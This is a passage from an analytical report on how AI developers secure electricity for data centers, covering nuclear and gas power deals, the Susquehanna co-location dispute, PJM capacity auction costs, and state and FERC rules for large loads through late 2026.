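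New reactors leave the buyer with more of the early risk. Oklo, which Sam Altman of OpenAI chaired until 2025, plans up to 16 small reactors totaling 1.2 GW in Pike County, Ohio. Meta is paying Oklo in advance, and Oklo is using the money to secure fuel and start site work, Power Magazine reports. If the project fails, Meta could lose some of that money without receiving any electricity. By November 2026 Oklo had arranged several years of fuel for up to five of the reactors, according to World Nuclear News' *Centrus, Oklo deal secures fuel for Ohio reactor deployment* (2026). The first reactor will start in 2030 at the earliest.

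Meta also agreed to fund the development of up to eight reactors by TerraPower. Meta's headline figure of 6.6 GW by 2035 consists of 2.6 GW from Vistra, mostly from existing reactors, and about 4 GW from two companies that have not yet supplied commercial power.

Google's October 2024 deal with Kairos Power is smaller, covering a series of reactors with up to 500 MW in total by 2035. In August 2025 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, agreed to buy up to 50 MW from the first reactor, which is planned to start in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in 2030. The utility puts the power on its grid, and Google gets the right to claim the clean energy. The deal may help the nuclear industry, but 50 MW in 2030 does little for a company that wants gigawatts before then. Young (2026) writes in *Is nuclear finally moving faster?* that costs remain high and some projects troubled, even after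 the reactor company X-energy received a permit.

### The dispute at Susquehanna

To get power faster, Amazon bought Talen's data center campus next to the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 2024, with an agreement to take power directly from the plant. In a co-location deal like this, the data center sits on the plant's side of the meter. Its owner can avoid some of the charges that grid customers pay for transmission lines, and the data center may be able to open before the utility has built new lines.

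The plant already had permission to send 300 MW directly to the campus. Talen, PJM and the local utility, PPL Electric Utilities, asked FERC to approve an amended connection agreement that would raise the limit to 480 MW. Two other utility companies, Exelon and American Electric Power, objected that the data center would still depend on the grid, for example when the reactor stopped, and that its exemption from transmission charges could shift up to $140 million a year in costs to other customers.

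FERC rejected the amendment in November 2024 by two votes to one, on a narrow legal ground. Anyone who wants to depart from PJM's standard connection agreement must show that something unusual about the project makes different terms necessary, and the majority held that PJM had not shown this. Commissioner Mark Christie added that co-location could have huge consequences for reliability and consumer costs. The chairman, Willie Phillips, dissented, arguing that the decision hurt reliability and national security, which he linked to American leadership in AI. The ruling did not ban co-location or take away the existing 300 MW, and FERC later ordered PJM to write general rules for such projects.

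Talen asked FERC to reconsider, and FERC refused in April 2025. Two months later Talen and Amazon announced a new contract that needed no FERC approval, Utility Dive reported. Talen would supply up to 1,920 MW over the grid, and the campus beside the plant would switch to grid supply after transmission work in spring 2026. PPL would deliver the power, so Amazon would pay for the wires as other customers do. Power Magazine's *Talen, Amazon Launch $18B Nuclear PPA* gives the contract's value as $18 billion over 17 years.

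The companies have not published the price, but these figures allow a rough estimate. If Amazon took all 1,920 MW at every hour from the first day, it would receive 286 TWh and pay $63 per MWh. But deliveries will reach the full amount only by 2032, according to Power Technology. If they rise steadily from 300 MW until then, the average price is about $76 per MWh, before transmission charges.

The $140 million that the objectors calculated comes to about $33 per MWh for a 480 MW data center running all year. That would add a lot to a power bill, but it is only about 3% of what the site would earn at the $10 billion per gigawatt assumed earlier. Within seven months of the refusal, Amazon accepted a contract with those charges for four times the power. This fits the prediction that developers will pay more to avoid delay, though Amazon may also have wanted a contract that could supply several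 sites.

The companies' positions only partly match the theories. Talen, which owns the plant, wanted to sell directly to the data center, and Exelon, which owns only wires, wanted its share of the transmission charges. But PPL also owns only wires in Pennsylvania, and it signed the agreement. A utility with a data center in its own territory may expect enough new business to make up for the charges it loses, while a utility elsewhere in PJM bears only the costs.

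### Gas turbines before permits

Elon Musk's xAI went further to avoid waiting for the grid. By spring 2025, it had as many as 35 gas turbines at its Colossus 1 site in Memphis, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center, and no air permit for them. The county health department treated them as temporary equipment that could run without a permit for up to 364 days. In July 2025, the department issued a permit for 15 turbines. When the NAACP, a civil rights organization, threatened to sue, xAI replied that its temporary units complied with all applicable laws.

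For Colossus 2, xAI put the turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The NAACP says in a lawsuit that xAI began installing and running 27 of them in August 2025 without a permit, and that they can emit large amounts of smog-forming nitrogen oxides, along with fine particles and formaldehyde. Mississippi's environmental regulator had exempted the turbines as "mobile" because they would stay for less than a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center*.

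The NAACP's lawyers say that no such exemption exists. "Mobile, temporary, portable, whatever you want to call them, turbines need air permits," one of them told Mississippi Today, in an article that DeSoto County News carried. The state regulator replied that federal requirements for mobile turbines did not cover temporary ones. Although the administration is enthusiastic about AI, its Environmental Protection Agency has ruled that such turbines need permits before they run. Drone footage showed some of them running nearly two weeks later, according to Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP in the case.

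Mississippi's regulator then gave xAI a permanent permit on March 10, 2026, for 41 turbines with about 1.2 GW of capacity, after a public hearing at which many residents opposed the project. Opponents appealed in April, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Groups appeal air permit for xAI’s personal power plant in North Mississippi* (2026). Hardiman's *State of Mississippi defends Elon Musk’s Southaven turbines* reports that the state has also defended the turbines against the NAACP's lawsuit, arguing that the case threatens its power to regulate its own environment.

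The plaintiffs seek up to $124,400 for each day of violation. A one-gigawatt site that earned $10 billion a year would bring in that much in under seven minutes. Even if a court counted each of the 27 turbines separately, the daily fine would equal about three hours of revenue. Such a company has little financial reason to wait for a permit unless it expects a court to shut the turbines down.

In January 2026 xAI announced a $20 billion data center in Mississippi, and state officials who want that investment may defend it without any pressure from Musk. xAI also faced a different regulator in Mississippi than in Memphis, although people on both sides of the state line breathe much of the same air. Both facts fit Lindblom's account of business power, in which officials try to attract investment that could go elsewhere. They do not show that xAI asked for favorable treatment or offered anything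 in return.

OpenAI's partners were less confrontational at Stargate's Abilene site. Texas regulators permitted a gas plant of about 360 MW there, which the companies describe mainly as backup. The site takes most of its electricity from the Texas grid, which gets large shares of its power from gas, wind and solar. At the site in September 2025, Altman acknowledged that the data center was burning gas and said he hoped Stargate would eventually use many other sources.

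### Buying the supplier

A developer that pays for its own power plant gains control but takes on risks that a seller would otherwise carry. In January 2026, OpenAI and SoftBank each invested $500 million in SB Energy, the SoftBank subsidiary developing the Milam County site in Texas. OpenAI also signed a 1.2 GW lease there (OpenAI, 2026). The companies say that new power generation for the site will protect Texas ratepayers, but they have not announced what fuel it will use or how long the lease will last.

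At Stargate's average cost of $50 billion per gigawatt, OpenAI's stake in SB Energy equals less than 1% of the cost of the Milam County site. The investment does more to strengthen OpenAI's relationship with its landlord than to fund capacity. SB Energy will also become a large customer of OpenAI, so OpenAI will be its tenant, supplier and part owner. SB Energy therefore has several reasons to treat OpenAI well, but trouble at OpenAI would also hurt it in several ways.

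Google chose full ownership. In December 2025 its parent company, Alphabet, agreed to buy Intersect Power for $4.75 billion in cash and take on its debt. Intersect develops solar farms and batteries, and plans power plants alongside data centers so that both can open together. In Davis and Cobb's ranking, full ownership is the method that most limits a company's freedom. Google can now decide which projects Intersect builds first, but it also bears the loss if one stalls.

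The richest buyers have more of these options. Energy executives told The Information that they avoid expensive deals with companies with "x" or "Open" in their names, or whose credit is less than pristine. A nuclear plant owner that plans around 20 years of payments needs a customer that will last that long. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta signed all the long nuclear contracts in the table below, while xAI bought turbines and OpenAI took a stake in its landlord. OpenAI can also benefit from its landlords' contracts. Oracle plans to subscribe to part of the output of the Point Beach nuclear plant in Wisconsin, where it is developing a Stargate site, if state regulators approve.

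| Deal | Size | Length | Fuel | Start | Public support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Constellation, Crane | 835 MW | 20 years | Restarted nuclear | 2027 | $1 billion federal loan; transfer of grid rights |
| Google and NextEra, Duane Arnold | 615 MW, mostly for Google | 25 years | Restarted nuclear | Late 2028 or early 2029 | Federal loan of up to $1.9 billion |
| Meta and Vistra | 2,176 MW, plus 433 MW of uprates | 20 years | Existing nuclear | December 2026; full by 2034 | Conditional federal loan of up to $4.2 billion |
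| Google and Constellation | 890 MW of uprates; 2,700 MW existing | 20 years; 15 years | Existing nuclear | First uprate by 2028 | None announced with the deal |
| Meta and Oklo | Up to 1.2 GW | Not public | New nuclear | 2030 at the earliest | Oklo has partnerships with the Department of Energy |
| Google and Kairos | Up to 500 MW; first plant 50 MW | Not public | New nuclear | 2030 | Federal funding for an earlier test reactor |
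| Amazon and Talen, Susquehanna | Up to 1,920 MW | 17 years, to 2042 | Existing nuclear | Already supplying; full by 2032 | Federal tax credits when power prices are low |
| xAI, Southaven | 41 turbines, about 1.2 GW | Own plant | Gas | First turbines August 2025 | State exemption from permits for temporary turbines |
| OpenAI and partners, Abilene | About 360 MW on site | Own plant | Gas, besides grid power | Site opened in 2025 | Local property tax breaks |
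| OpenAI and SB Energy, Milam County | 1.2 GW lease | Not public | Not announced | Not announced | None announced |
| Google and Intersect | $4.75 billion purchase | Ownership | Mainly solar and batteries | Depends on the project | None announced with the purchase |

### From wind and solar to gas and nuclear

Before the AI boom, technology companies bought mostly wind and solar power. They usually matched their purchases to their electricity use over a whole year, so a solar farm's afternoon output could offset a data center's demand at night. Since 2017, Google has bought enough renewable energy to match its annual use. This method cut companies' reported emissions, but when wind and solar output fell short, data centers still relied on whatever plants were available to the grid.

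A gigawatt campus needs power day and night and may be too large for the local grid to supply at short notice. Gas turbines on the developer's own site can provide constant power without waiting for the grid. Williams, a pipeline company, is building a gas plant for Meta's Socrates project in Ohio, and the gas producer EQT has agreed to supply a proposed off-grid site at Homer City, Pennsylvania, with up to 4.4 GW. Gas executives told The Information that the AI race had brought them the capital and political backing to build where opponents had once made them cancel projects. Ann Davis Vaughan, who interviewed them, wrote that the technology companies had softened their stance on fossil fuels.

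Speed explains the move toward gas better than the move toward nuclear. A contract with a running reactor can start within a year, but the restarts take about three years from signing, and the new reactors will open in 2030 or later. Nuclear plants offer round-the-clock power that companies can still count as carbon-free. The present government also favors them. The 2025 tax law that created the program behind the Crane loan also cut short the tax credits for wind and solar. A developer that wanted federal support therefore had reason to switch from wind and solar to nuclear, even if it did not need the power quickly.

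Federal lending now favors plants that can run at any hour. In February 2026 the Department of Energy closed a $26.5 billion loan package for two subsidiaries of the utility Southern Company to support nuclear upgrades and 5 GW of new gas generation, according to Power Magazine. The department says the loans will save customers in Georgia and Alabama more than $7 billion. The utilities would probably have built some of these plants anyway, since demand there was already growing.

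The shift is incomplete. Google's purchase of Intersect was a large investment in solar power and batteries, and clean energy companies told The Information that they were happy to build solar and battery farms with gas as backup. The Associated Press' *As gas plants rise to power AI, renewable energy allies are fighting* (2026) reports that renewable energy groups are also fighting for cleaner alternatives to new gas plants. Some sites may use gas turbines for a few years and then connect to a cleaner grid, but Mississippi's permanent permit for xAI suggests that others will keep them.

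Google's and Microsoft's emissions have risen despite their climate pledges. Google aimed for net-zero emissions by 2030, but reported that its 2023 emissions were 48% above their 2019 level. Microsoft promised to remove more carbon than it emits by 2030, but reported in 2025 that its emissions had risen 23% since 2020. Much of that growth came from suppliers and construction rather than electricity. Power from gas plants would make the targets harder to meet. A gas plant that supplied 1 GW all year and emitted 0.4 metric tons of carbon dioxide per MWh would release 3.5 million tons, about a quarter of the 14.3 million that Google reported for 2023.

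Nuclear contracts count toward these targets, but their climate benefit depends on what would have happened without them. A restarted plant adds carbon-free electricity, while a contract with a plant that would have kept running mostly changes who can claim its output.

### Secret terms and shared interests

Companies publish the parts of these contracts that they want investors and officials to see, such as capacity, jobs and total investment. They seldom publish the price, the penalties for late delivery, the buyer's right to end the contract or the minimum the buyer must pay. Sometimes they don't even name the buyer. Vistra first described the customer for 1,200 MW of its nuclear capacity only as a "large, investment-grade company", and later named it as Amazon, according to World Nuclear News' *Amazon and Meta agreements boost Vistra nuclear plants*. Without these terms, outsiders can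 tell in general who carries a risk, but often not how much of it they carry.

The technology companies signed their power contracts before the government offered the loans. Microsoft signed 14 months before the Crane loan, Google 11 months before the loan for Duane Arnold, and Meta nine months before the conditional commitment to Vistra. The government offered all this money to plant owners, who by then had a customer to show lenders. Officials may have hinted at the loans before the contracts were signed, but none of the published terms ties a loan to a technology company's position on AI policy. Microsoft also signed under Biden, so it cannot have chosen the Crane deal simply to please the Trump administration.

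Plant owners have been the most open in thanking officials. Converge Digest reports that when NextEra announced its deal with Google, NextEra's chief executive, John Ketchum, credited "the leadership of the Trump Administration". NextEra needed a license for a reactor, and it has since tried to buy the utility Dominion Energy, a purchase that requires regulators' approval. It would therefore benefit from good relations with officials even if it sold no power to Google.

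Developers also describe their power deals in terms that the government likes. Meta presented its nuclear agreements as a way to power American leadership in AI. A company that needs permits has reason to talk this way, and it may also believe what it says. The published contracts contain no demand or promise that would show a political bargain, and they don't record the positions the companies took in private.

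## What rate cases, capacity auctions and price studies show

Technology companies rarely publish what they pay for power, but other customers' prices are mostly public. State commissions set many of them in rate cases, proceedings in which a utility presents its costs and argues with customer groups over who should pay them. Grid operators publish their auction results. These records help explain why officials who want AI investment have begun to attach conditions to it.

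### How a data center can raise other people's bills

A utility spreads the cost of its wires, substations and any power plants it owns over all its customers. Suppose these costs are $1 billion a year, and the utility divides its costs in proportion to demand. A data center then connects and accounts for a fifth of total demand. If serving it adds $50 million a year, the other customers pay four-fifths of $1.05 billion, or $840 million, and save $160 million. If it adds $400 million a year, they pay $1.12 billion, which is $120 million more than before. They break even if it adds $250 million. If the utility takes on the extra $400 million a year and the data center never opens, the other customers owe the whole $1.4 billion.

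The result depends heavily on how much spare capacity the grid has. American electricity demand grew by about 0.1% a year between 2005 and 2019 and by 1.7% a year between 2020 and 2025 (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026, *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers*). After years of almost no growth, many utilities could probably serve their first large data centers with equipment they already had. Later ones are more likely to need new power lines and plants.

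A data center can also raise bills by making electricity scarcer, even if it pays for every wire it uses. Suppose a region buys 130,000 MW of capacity at $100 per MW per day for a year, which costs $4.7 billion. Data centers add 5,000 MW of demand, so the region has to accept offers from more expensive plants, and the price paid to all plants rises to $200. The original customers now pay $9.5 billion for the same amount of capacity, while the data centers pay $365 million. The increase in the original customers' payments goes to the owners of power plants, including plants that have run for decades. A state commission can correct an unfair division of grid costs, but it has no authority over wholesale prices.

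### PJM's capacity auctions

In outline, PJM runs its capacity market by estimating how much capacity its region will need at the peak of a future year, adding a reserve, and inviting plant owners to offer theirs. It accepts the cheapest offers first and pays all the owners it accepts the price at which supply meets demand. Customers can sell a promise to cut their use at peak times in the same auction. PJM counts only the output it expects to have in an emergency, so a solar farm counts for much less than its rated capacity.

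The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) lists the prices from the last five main auctions. PJM's announcements confirm the two latest, $333.44 (PJM, 2025) and $325 (PJM, 2026).

| Delivery year, from June to May | Price per MW-day | Cost of 1,000 MW for 365 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $10.6 million |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $98.5 million |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $120.1 million |
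| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $121.7 million |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $118.6 million |

Prices leveled off after 2026/27 because PJM capped them. The cap grew out of an agreement with Governor Shapiro of Pennsylvania, and PJM has since extended it to four auctions. The market monitor estimated that the cap saved customers $13.1 billion in the first two auctions, Utility Dive reported. Without the cap, the price in the July 2026 auction, for 2028/29, would have reached $554.72, and $776.69 around Chicago, according to New Project Media's *PJM auction hits price cap, clears 6.8 GW short of reliability requirement*. At $554.72, 1,000 MW of capacity would have cost $202 million a year.

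The cap lowers bills but does nothing to end the shortage. The July auction left PJM 6,831 MW short of the capacity it needs to meet its reliability standard, which allows one shortage every ten years. It was the second consecutive region-wide shortfall. PJM says it will operate with thinner reserves and more risk, but that blackouts will not necessarily follow. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributes the earlier shortfall to a surge in data center demand combined with supply-chain problems.

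High prices have so far attracted few new plants, although that is their purpose. Only 525 MW of the 138,318 MW that PJM bought in July came from new plants or upgrades. New Jersey's investigators think investors are holding back because they cannot tell how many data centers will be built or how PJM will change its market. Meanwhile, the owners of existing plants collect the higher price. They include Constellation, Vistra and Talen, which also sell nuclear power to technology companies, so they gain both from selling to data centers and from the scarcity that data centers cause.

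The increase affects other businesses too. According to Utility Dive, Peter Cavan of Unison Energy estimated that a 10 MW industrial customer's capacity charge would rise from about $6,000 a month in 2024 to roughly $70,000 in 2028. Household bills rise by a smaller percentage because capacity is only part of the wholesale cost of electricity, which is itself only part of the bill.

### How much of the increase data centers caused

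PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimates how much data centers add to what customers owe by recalculating each capacity auction without existing or forecast data centers, then comparing the totals. For 2026/27, it found that data centers added $7.3 billion, raising the total by 82%. The same $7.3 billion is 45% of the final total, and people cite both percentages in the debate.

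In the July 2026 auction, data centers accounted for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion total, or 38%, the monitor's president, Joseph Bowring, told Utility Dive. Over the last four auctions they accounted for $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion, or 46%. If PJM's 67 million residents split the $6.3 billion evenly, each would pay $94 for the year, or about $8 a month. Households will pay less than that on average, because businesses and the data centers themselves cover much of the $6.3 billion, and because some utilities own power plants or have contracts that protect them from the auction price.

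The data centers' share fell from 45% to 38% because the cap held the actual total near $16 billion while the total without data centers rose from about $8.9 billion to $10.1 billion. The drop doesn't mean that data centers matter less. Without a cap, the July total would have been about $28 billion at the $554.72 price, and the data centers' share would almost certainly have been larger.

The monitor's method assumes that the same plants would have made the same offers without data centers, though some owners might have closed plants if they had expected low prices. It also attributes the whole increase to one group of customers. In a tight market, removing any other group of the same size would lower the price about as much, so the results for several groups could add up to more than 100%. The estimate is best read as how much less customers would have paid without data centers. This is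 a fair measure of data centers' effect, but it does not determine what they ought to pay.

Analysts at SemiAnalysis put more of the blame on PJM. For *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) and their team spent six months rebuilding the model that PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy. They estimate that errors in the model cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027, and they call PJM's auction design the main reason that bills in the region have risen by about 20%. SemiAnalysis sells its own model of the American grid, so it has some interest in finding fault with PJM's. The two accounts are compatible, because if PJM buys too much capacity for each unit of expected demand, new data centers will raise the price more than they would if the model were accurate.

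### Why the price studies disagree

Outside PJM's auctions, the evidence appears contradictory. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle compared American states between 2019 and 2024 and found that average inflation-adjusted retail prices tended to fall where demand grew more. Bloomberg found in 2025 that wholesale electricity in some areas near data centers cost as much as 267% more than five years earlier. ICF, a consulting firm, forecast that bills could be 15% to 40% higher by 2030.

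Much of the disagreement comes from the different periods the studies cover. The Berkeley Lab and Brattle study ends in 2024, before customers began to pay PJM's higher capacity prices in June 2025. It mostly covers years when utilities could spread existing costs over more sales, as in the example where other customers saved $160 million. ICF forecasts years when utilities will need new plants and lines. The past saving and the forecast increase could both be correct, even in the same state.

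How a new customer affects other customers' bills also depends on the region. A monopoly utility with spare plants can pass the benefit of a new customer on to its other customers if its commission requires it. In PJM, the same customer raises the price that everyone pays for capacity. A national average mixes these cases, and a state-level study can miss a local shortage.

The studies also measure different prices. Bloomberg used wholesale prices at particular points on the grid, which can change sharply when a nearby line is full. Utilities spread those changes over a wide area before they reach customers' bills. Bloomberg's starting point was also low, because the pandemic had cut demand for electricity and gas in 2020. Higher prices near data centers are weak evidence that the data centers caused them, since companies often build near cities and busy transmission lines, where prices might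 have risen anyway.

Average retail prices can mislead in the opposite direction. If households buy 100 units of electricity at 16 cents each and a data center then buys 25 units at 8 cents each, the average price falls from 16 cents to 14.4, but households still pay 16. A falling average therefore helps households only if their own rates fall too.

In *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025), Eliza Martin and Ari Peskoe of Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative reviewed nearly 50 regulatory proceedings and described how utilities can subsidize data centers at other customers' expense. A utility can offer a discount in a special contract, ask the commission to keep the terms confidential, and recover the difference in its next rate case. It can also include the cost of new transmission in charges that all customers share. Averch and Johnson's theory explains why utilities might want to do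 this. Because so many of the contracts are secret, Martin and Peskoe could more easily show how subsidies might reach data centers than how large they are.

| Work | Period | Region | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Lab and Brattle | 2019 to 2024 | US states | Average retail prices | Demand growth tended to lower them |
| Bloomberg | 2020 to 2025 | Points on US grids | Wholesale prices | Up to 267% higher near data centers |
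| Martin and Peskoe | Proceedings up to 2025 | Many states | Rules and contracts | Several routes for hidden subsidies |
| Market monitor | Auctions for 2025/26 to 2028/29 | PJM | Capacity charges | 46% due to data centers |
| ICF | Forecast to 2030 | United States | Bills | 15% to 40% higher |

On this evidence, data centers probably lowered some people's bills until about 2024 and have clearly raised capacity costs in PJM since then. Their effect on bills in the South and West is harder to judge because prices there depend on rate cases still to come. A politician can find a respectable study to support the claim that data centers raise bills or the claim that they lower them, and a utility that wants a data center can honestly cite savings that a consumer advocate in another state would not find there.

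### Making large customers commit

AEP Ohio, which delivers power in Columbus and other parts of the state, stopped accepting new data centers in central Ohio in 2023 because requests far exceeded what its lines could carry. It then proposed a large-load tariff, a set of rates and terms for very large customers, and Ohio's utility commission approved a version in July 2025. New data centers of more than 25 MW must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years, including a ramp-up period. They must also show that they can afford these payments, and they owe a fee if they leave early.

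A company that reserves 1,000 MW but uses only 300 must therefore pay for 850. This protects other customers in the worst case from the earlier example, where a utility builds for a data center that never opens. It also discourages developers from requesting power for the same project in several places. After the commission approved the tariff, AEP Ohio's list of requests fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. Some of the missing projects may have moved to other states, but many were probably never serious.

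Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft opposed AEP Ohio's terms and proposed lighter ones, arguing that the utility was singling out data centers. The commission's staff and the state's consumer advocate sided with the utility. Power producers had less at stake, because the tariff covers delivering electricity, not generating it. The four technology companies, among the richest in the world, lost to a local utility that controlled something they needed. Their opposition is some evidence against the prediction that developers care little about price, though a 12-year commitment is also a large risk for a company that may want to move its chips after five years.

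The Texas legislature passed Senate Bill 6 in June 2025, which makes customers of 75 MW or more pay the cost of connecting to the grid. The law lets the state's utility commission order them to reduce their demand or disconnect in an emergency, as Troutman's *Federal and State Policymakers Target AI Data Centers* (2026) explains. It also lets the state review new deals that place large customers beside existing power plants.

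The bill divided the industry. Utilities that own transmission lines had reason to welcome rules that would screen out speculative requests. Power producers were wary of the review, which could delay or reshape contracts like the one between Talen and Amazon. Data center owners generally preferred voluntary, paid cuts in power use to compulsory ones. Even so, Texas remained a popular place to build, and Stargate's Abilene site kept growing after the law passed, which suggests that a state offering quick connections can demand a lot in return.

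Oregon requires customers of 20 MW or more to buy power from regulated utilities for at least ten years and to pay for the additional infrastructure they need. California and New Jersey have told their commissions to study the problem first. According to Troutman, more than 40 states had passed or were considering laws on data centers by early 2026. The White House has asked technology companies to pledge voluntarily to cover such infrastructure costs nationwide.

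### Rules for data centers beside power plants

Tariffs like AEP Ohio's apply to customers who use the grid in the ordinary way. After FERC rejected the Susquehanna amendment in 2024, PJM still had no general rules for a data center that takes most of its power directly from a power plant next door. Constellation, which wanted such deals at its reactors, complained to FERC that utilities were blocking them. Exelon repeated the objection it had raised at Susquehanna.

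FERC decided in December 2025 that PJM's lack of clear rules for data centers beside power plants was unjust and unreasonable, the legal test for changing a rate. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026) describes the options PJM must offer these data centers. They can take full grid service, with an interim version that PJM can interrupt until the necessary upgrades are finished. They can also reserve a fixed amount of grid power smaller than their total demand, or use the grid only when it has spare capacity.

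The objectors at Susquehanna estimated the disputed charges at $140 million a year for 480 MW, or about $292,000 per MW. At that rate, a 500 MW data center would pay $146 million a year for full grid service. If it had its own power plant and reserved only 50 MW from the grid, it would pay $14.6 million, but it would have to cut its demand to 50 MW whenever the plant stopped. It might also open sooner, since PJM would plan for only the 50 MW. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* notes that this arrangement could let developers avoid expensive upgrades and long delays.

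The order also protects other customers from losing a plant they rely on. According to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*, an existing plant cannot withdraw its output from the grid to serve a data center until the upgrades needed for reliability are in service, and the plant's owner must pay for those upgrades. This makes deals with running reactors less attractive than deals with new plants.

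Each side therefore got part of what it wanted. Power producers and data center owners got clear rules, and utilities got an end to rules that let large customers subtract their own generation before PJM calculated their grid charges. FERC confirmed most of the order in June 2026. Commissioner Judy Chang agreed but warned that data centers that buy little grid service might still shift costs to others. FERC put off deciding whether to charge these data centers for relying on the grid as a backup.

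### The Energy Secretary's request

In October 2025 Chris Wright, the energy secretary, directed FERC to consider a national rule for connecting large customers. White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules* describes his proposal, which covered customers of 20 MW or more. It would have standardized deposits, studied these customers together with new power plants, and made them pay for 100% of the grid upgrades they caused. An administration eager for AI thus asked data centers to pay more in return for faster connections, as the high cost of delay would lead one to expect.

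The main objection was over who should decide how customers connect. States have traditionally controlled this, and state regulators opposed what they saw as a federal takeover. Many utilities also preferred to keep dealing with their state commissions. Data center owners and the power producers that hoped to sell to them stood to gain from a faster, more uniform process. FERC received more than 3,500 pages of comments from nearly 175 parties.

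On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered the six grid operators under its authority to defend their existing rules for large customers or propose better ones, instead of issuing the national rule. The orders cover customers of 50 MW or more that connect to high-voltage lines. FERC thought a connection study should take no more than 60 to 90 days; some now take about nine months. It also wanted customers to guarantee a minimum payment toward the grid, so that others would not pay for upgrades if a data center was never built. In the announcement, FERC chairman Laura Swett said the orders would give investors certainty and protect existing deals.

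FERC "stops short of fulfilling the Trump administration's wishes" by leaving state authority over connections alone, according to Sorg and Paullin (2026) in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*. But FERC kept the rulemaking open for possible use in regions without a grid operator, and Commissioner David LaCerte warned that it would use more of its power if states moved too slowly. Consumer advocates from five states complained that FERC's order to PJM did not settle who would pay for upgrades to the wider network, according to Howland (2026) in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*.

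The grid operators filed their proposals on November 16, 2026. Howland (2026) reports in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* that PJM wants to study new customers and new power plants together in a one-year review. The review would take at least nine months longer than the connection study FERC had in mind, although it would cover more. At the revenue assumed earlier, nine extra months would cost the owner of a finished 1 GW site $7.5 billion. Other parties have 30 days to comment, so FERC is unlikely to decide before mid-December.

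### What a promise to cut demand is worth

A data center that agrees to use less power when the grid is short, known as curtailable load, causes fewer of the costs in this dispute because it cuts its demand during the peak hours that require extra plants and lines. A 1 GW site that earns $10 billion a year loses about $1.1 million for each hour it shuts down completely. At PJM's latest price, 1 GW of capacity costs $118.6 million a year. The site would therefore save money if it could avoid that charge by shutting down for fewer than 104 hours a year, or about 1% of the time.

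The promise is worth far more if it brings an earlier connection. A six-month delay can cost $5 billion, which is more than the cost of 4,000 hours of shutdown. A data center with its own generators or batteries might not have to stop its chips. Developers still have reasons to resist. Inference is hard to interrupt, and a landlord that has promised its tenant constant power may owe compensation for each cut. Troutman expects landlords and tenants to bargain over this risk in their leases.

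PJM has struggled to turn this into a rule. It dropped an early plan for customers without guaranteed capacity after wide opposition from its members, Utility Dive reported. It then proposed to connect large customers quickly but cut their supply during shortages if they had not brought matching new generation. FERC rejected most of that plan on October 9, 2026, because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared to discriminate against some customers (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). FERC accepts a lesser service more readily when a customer chooses it than when a grid operator imposes it.

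PJM cannot turn data centers away, either. RTO Insider's *FERC Denies IMM Complaint* reports that the market monitor asked FERC to establish that PJM had the authority to reject large customers it could not serve reliably, and that FERC denied the complaint. FERC said it was considering the same issues in other cases. For now, PJM runs the largest American power market but has little leverage over the customers straining it. It can make them wait for a study, but it cannot refuse them or decide alone what they should pay.

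### Who pays for the missing capacity

To cover its shortage, PJM planned a special purchase, called the reliability backstop, of about 6,800 MW from new plants and other sources. Maryland's consumer advocate objected that the purchase could expose customers to as much as $562 million in long-term costs (Azhar, 2026, *Maryland Consumer Advocate Challenges PJM Plan to Buy Power*). FERC approved only part of the plan in September 2026 because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM postponed the purchase. FERC Chair Swett called the situation a "mess" (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*).

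The Department of Energy also intervened on the side of customers. It wants data centers connected quickly but does not want to answer for higher bills. In a rare filing at FERC, it urged PJM to track whether each data center opens, shrinks or disappears, so that PJM could charge the cost of new plants to the companies responsible (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*).

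Utilities in PJM then lowered their forecasts of demand from large customers. Howland (2026), in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*, reports that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said the backstop might shrink to as little as 630 MW. At July's capacity price, the 6,170 MW difference would cost $732 million a year. Such a large revision within a few months supports the consumer advocates' fear that customers are paying for data centers that may never exist.

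The next main auction, for 2029/30, is due on December 9, 2026. In November, the market monitor and state consumer advocates urged PJM to delay it until data centers were removed from the forecast (Howland, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*, 2026). PJM's board refused. Advocates from Maryland, Delaware, Illinois, Pennsylvania and Ohio then asked FERC to postpone the auction and order a separate one in which data center companies would pay for their own capacity. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, supports the request (Focal News, *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction*, 2026).

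PJM replied that a change this sweeping did not belong in an emergency case less than two weeks before the auction, and that the price cap already protects customers. It also warned that leaving data centers out could make the grid less reliable, which is true if they open. Exelon has instead asked FERC to order PJM to hold a "prompt" auction, according to Howland (2026), in *Exelon, Invenergy complaints at FERC seek capacity market changes*. A prompt auction takes place shortly before the year it covers, so PJM would know which data centers had been built, but owners of new plants would have less notice of what they would earn.

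Exelon's utilities own wires but no power plants, so high capacity prices anger their customers without earning them a profit. On capacity prices, they have more in common with consumer advocates than with Constellation, which was part of Exelon until 2022. The advocates want a decision before December 9 because FERC may be unable to order a rerun or refunds once PJM has run the auction.

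## What policy filings, lobbying records and coalitions show

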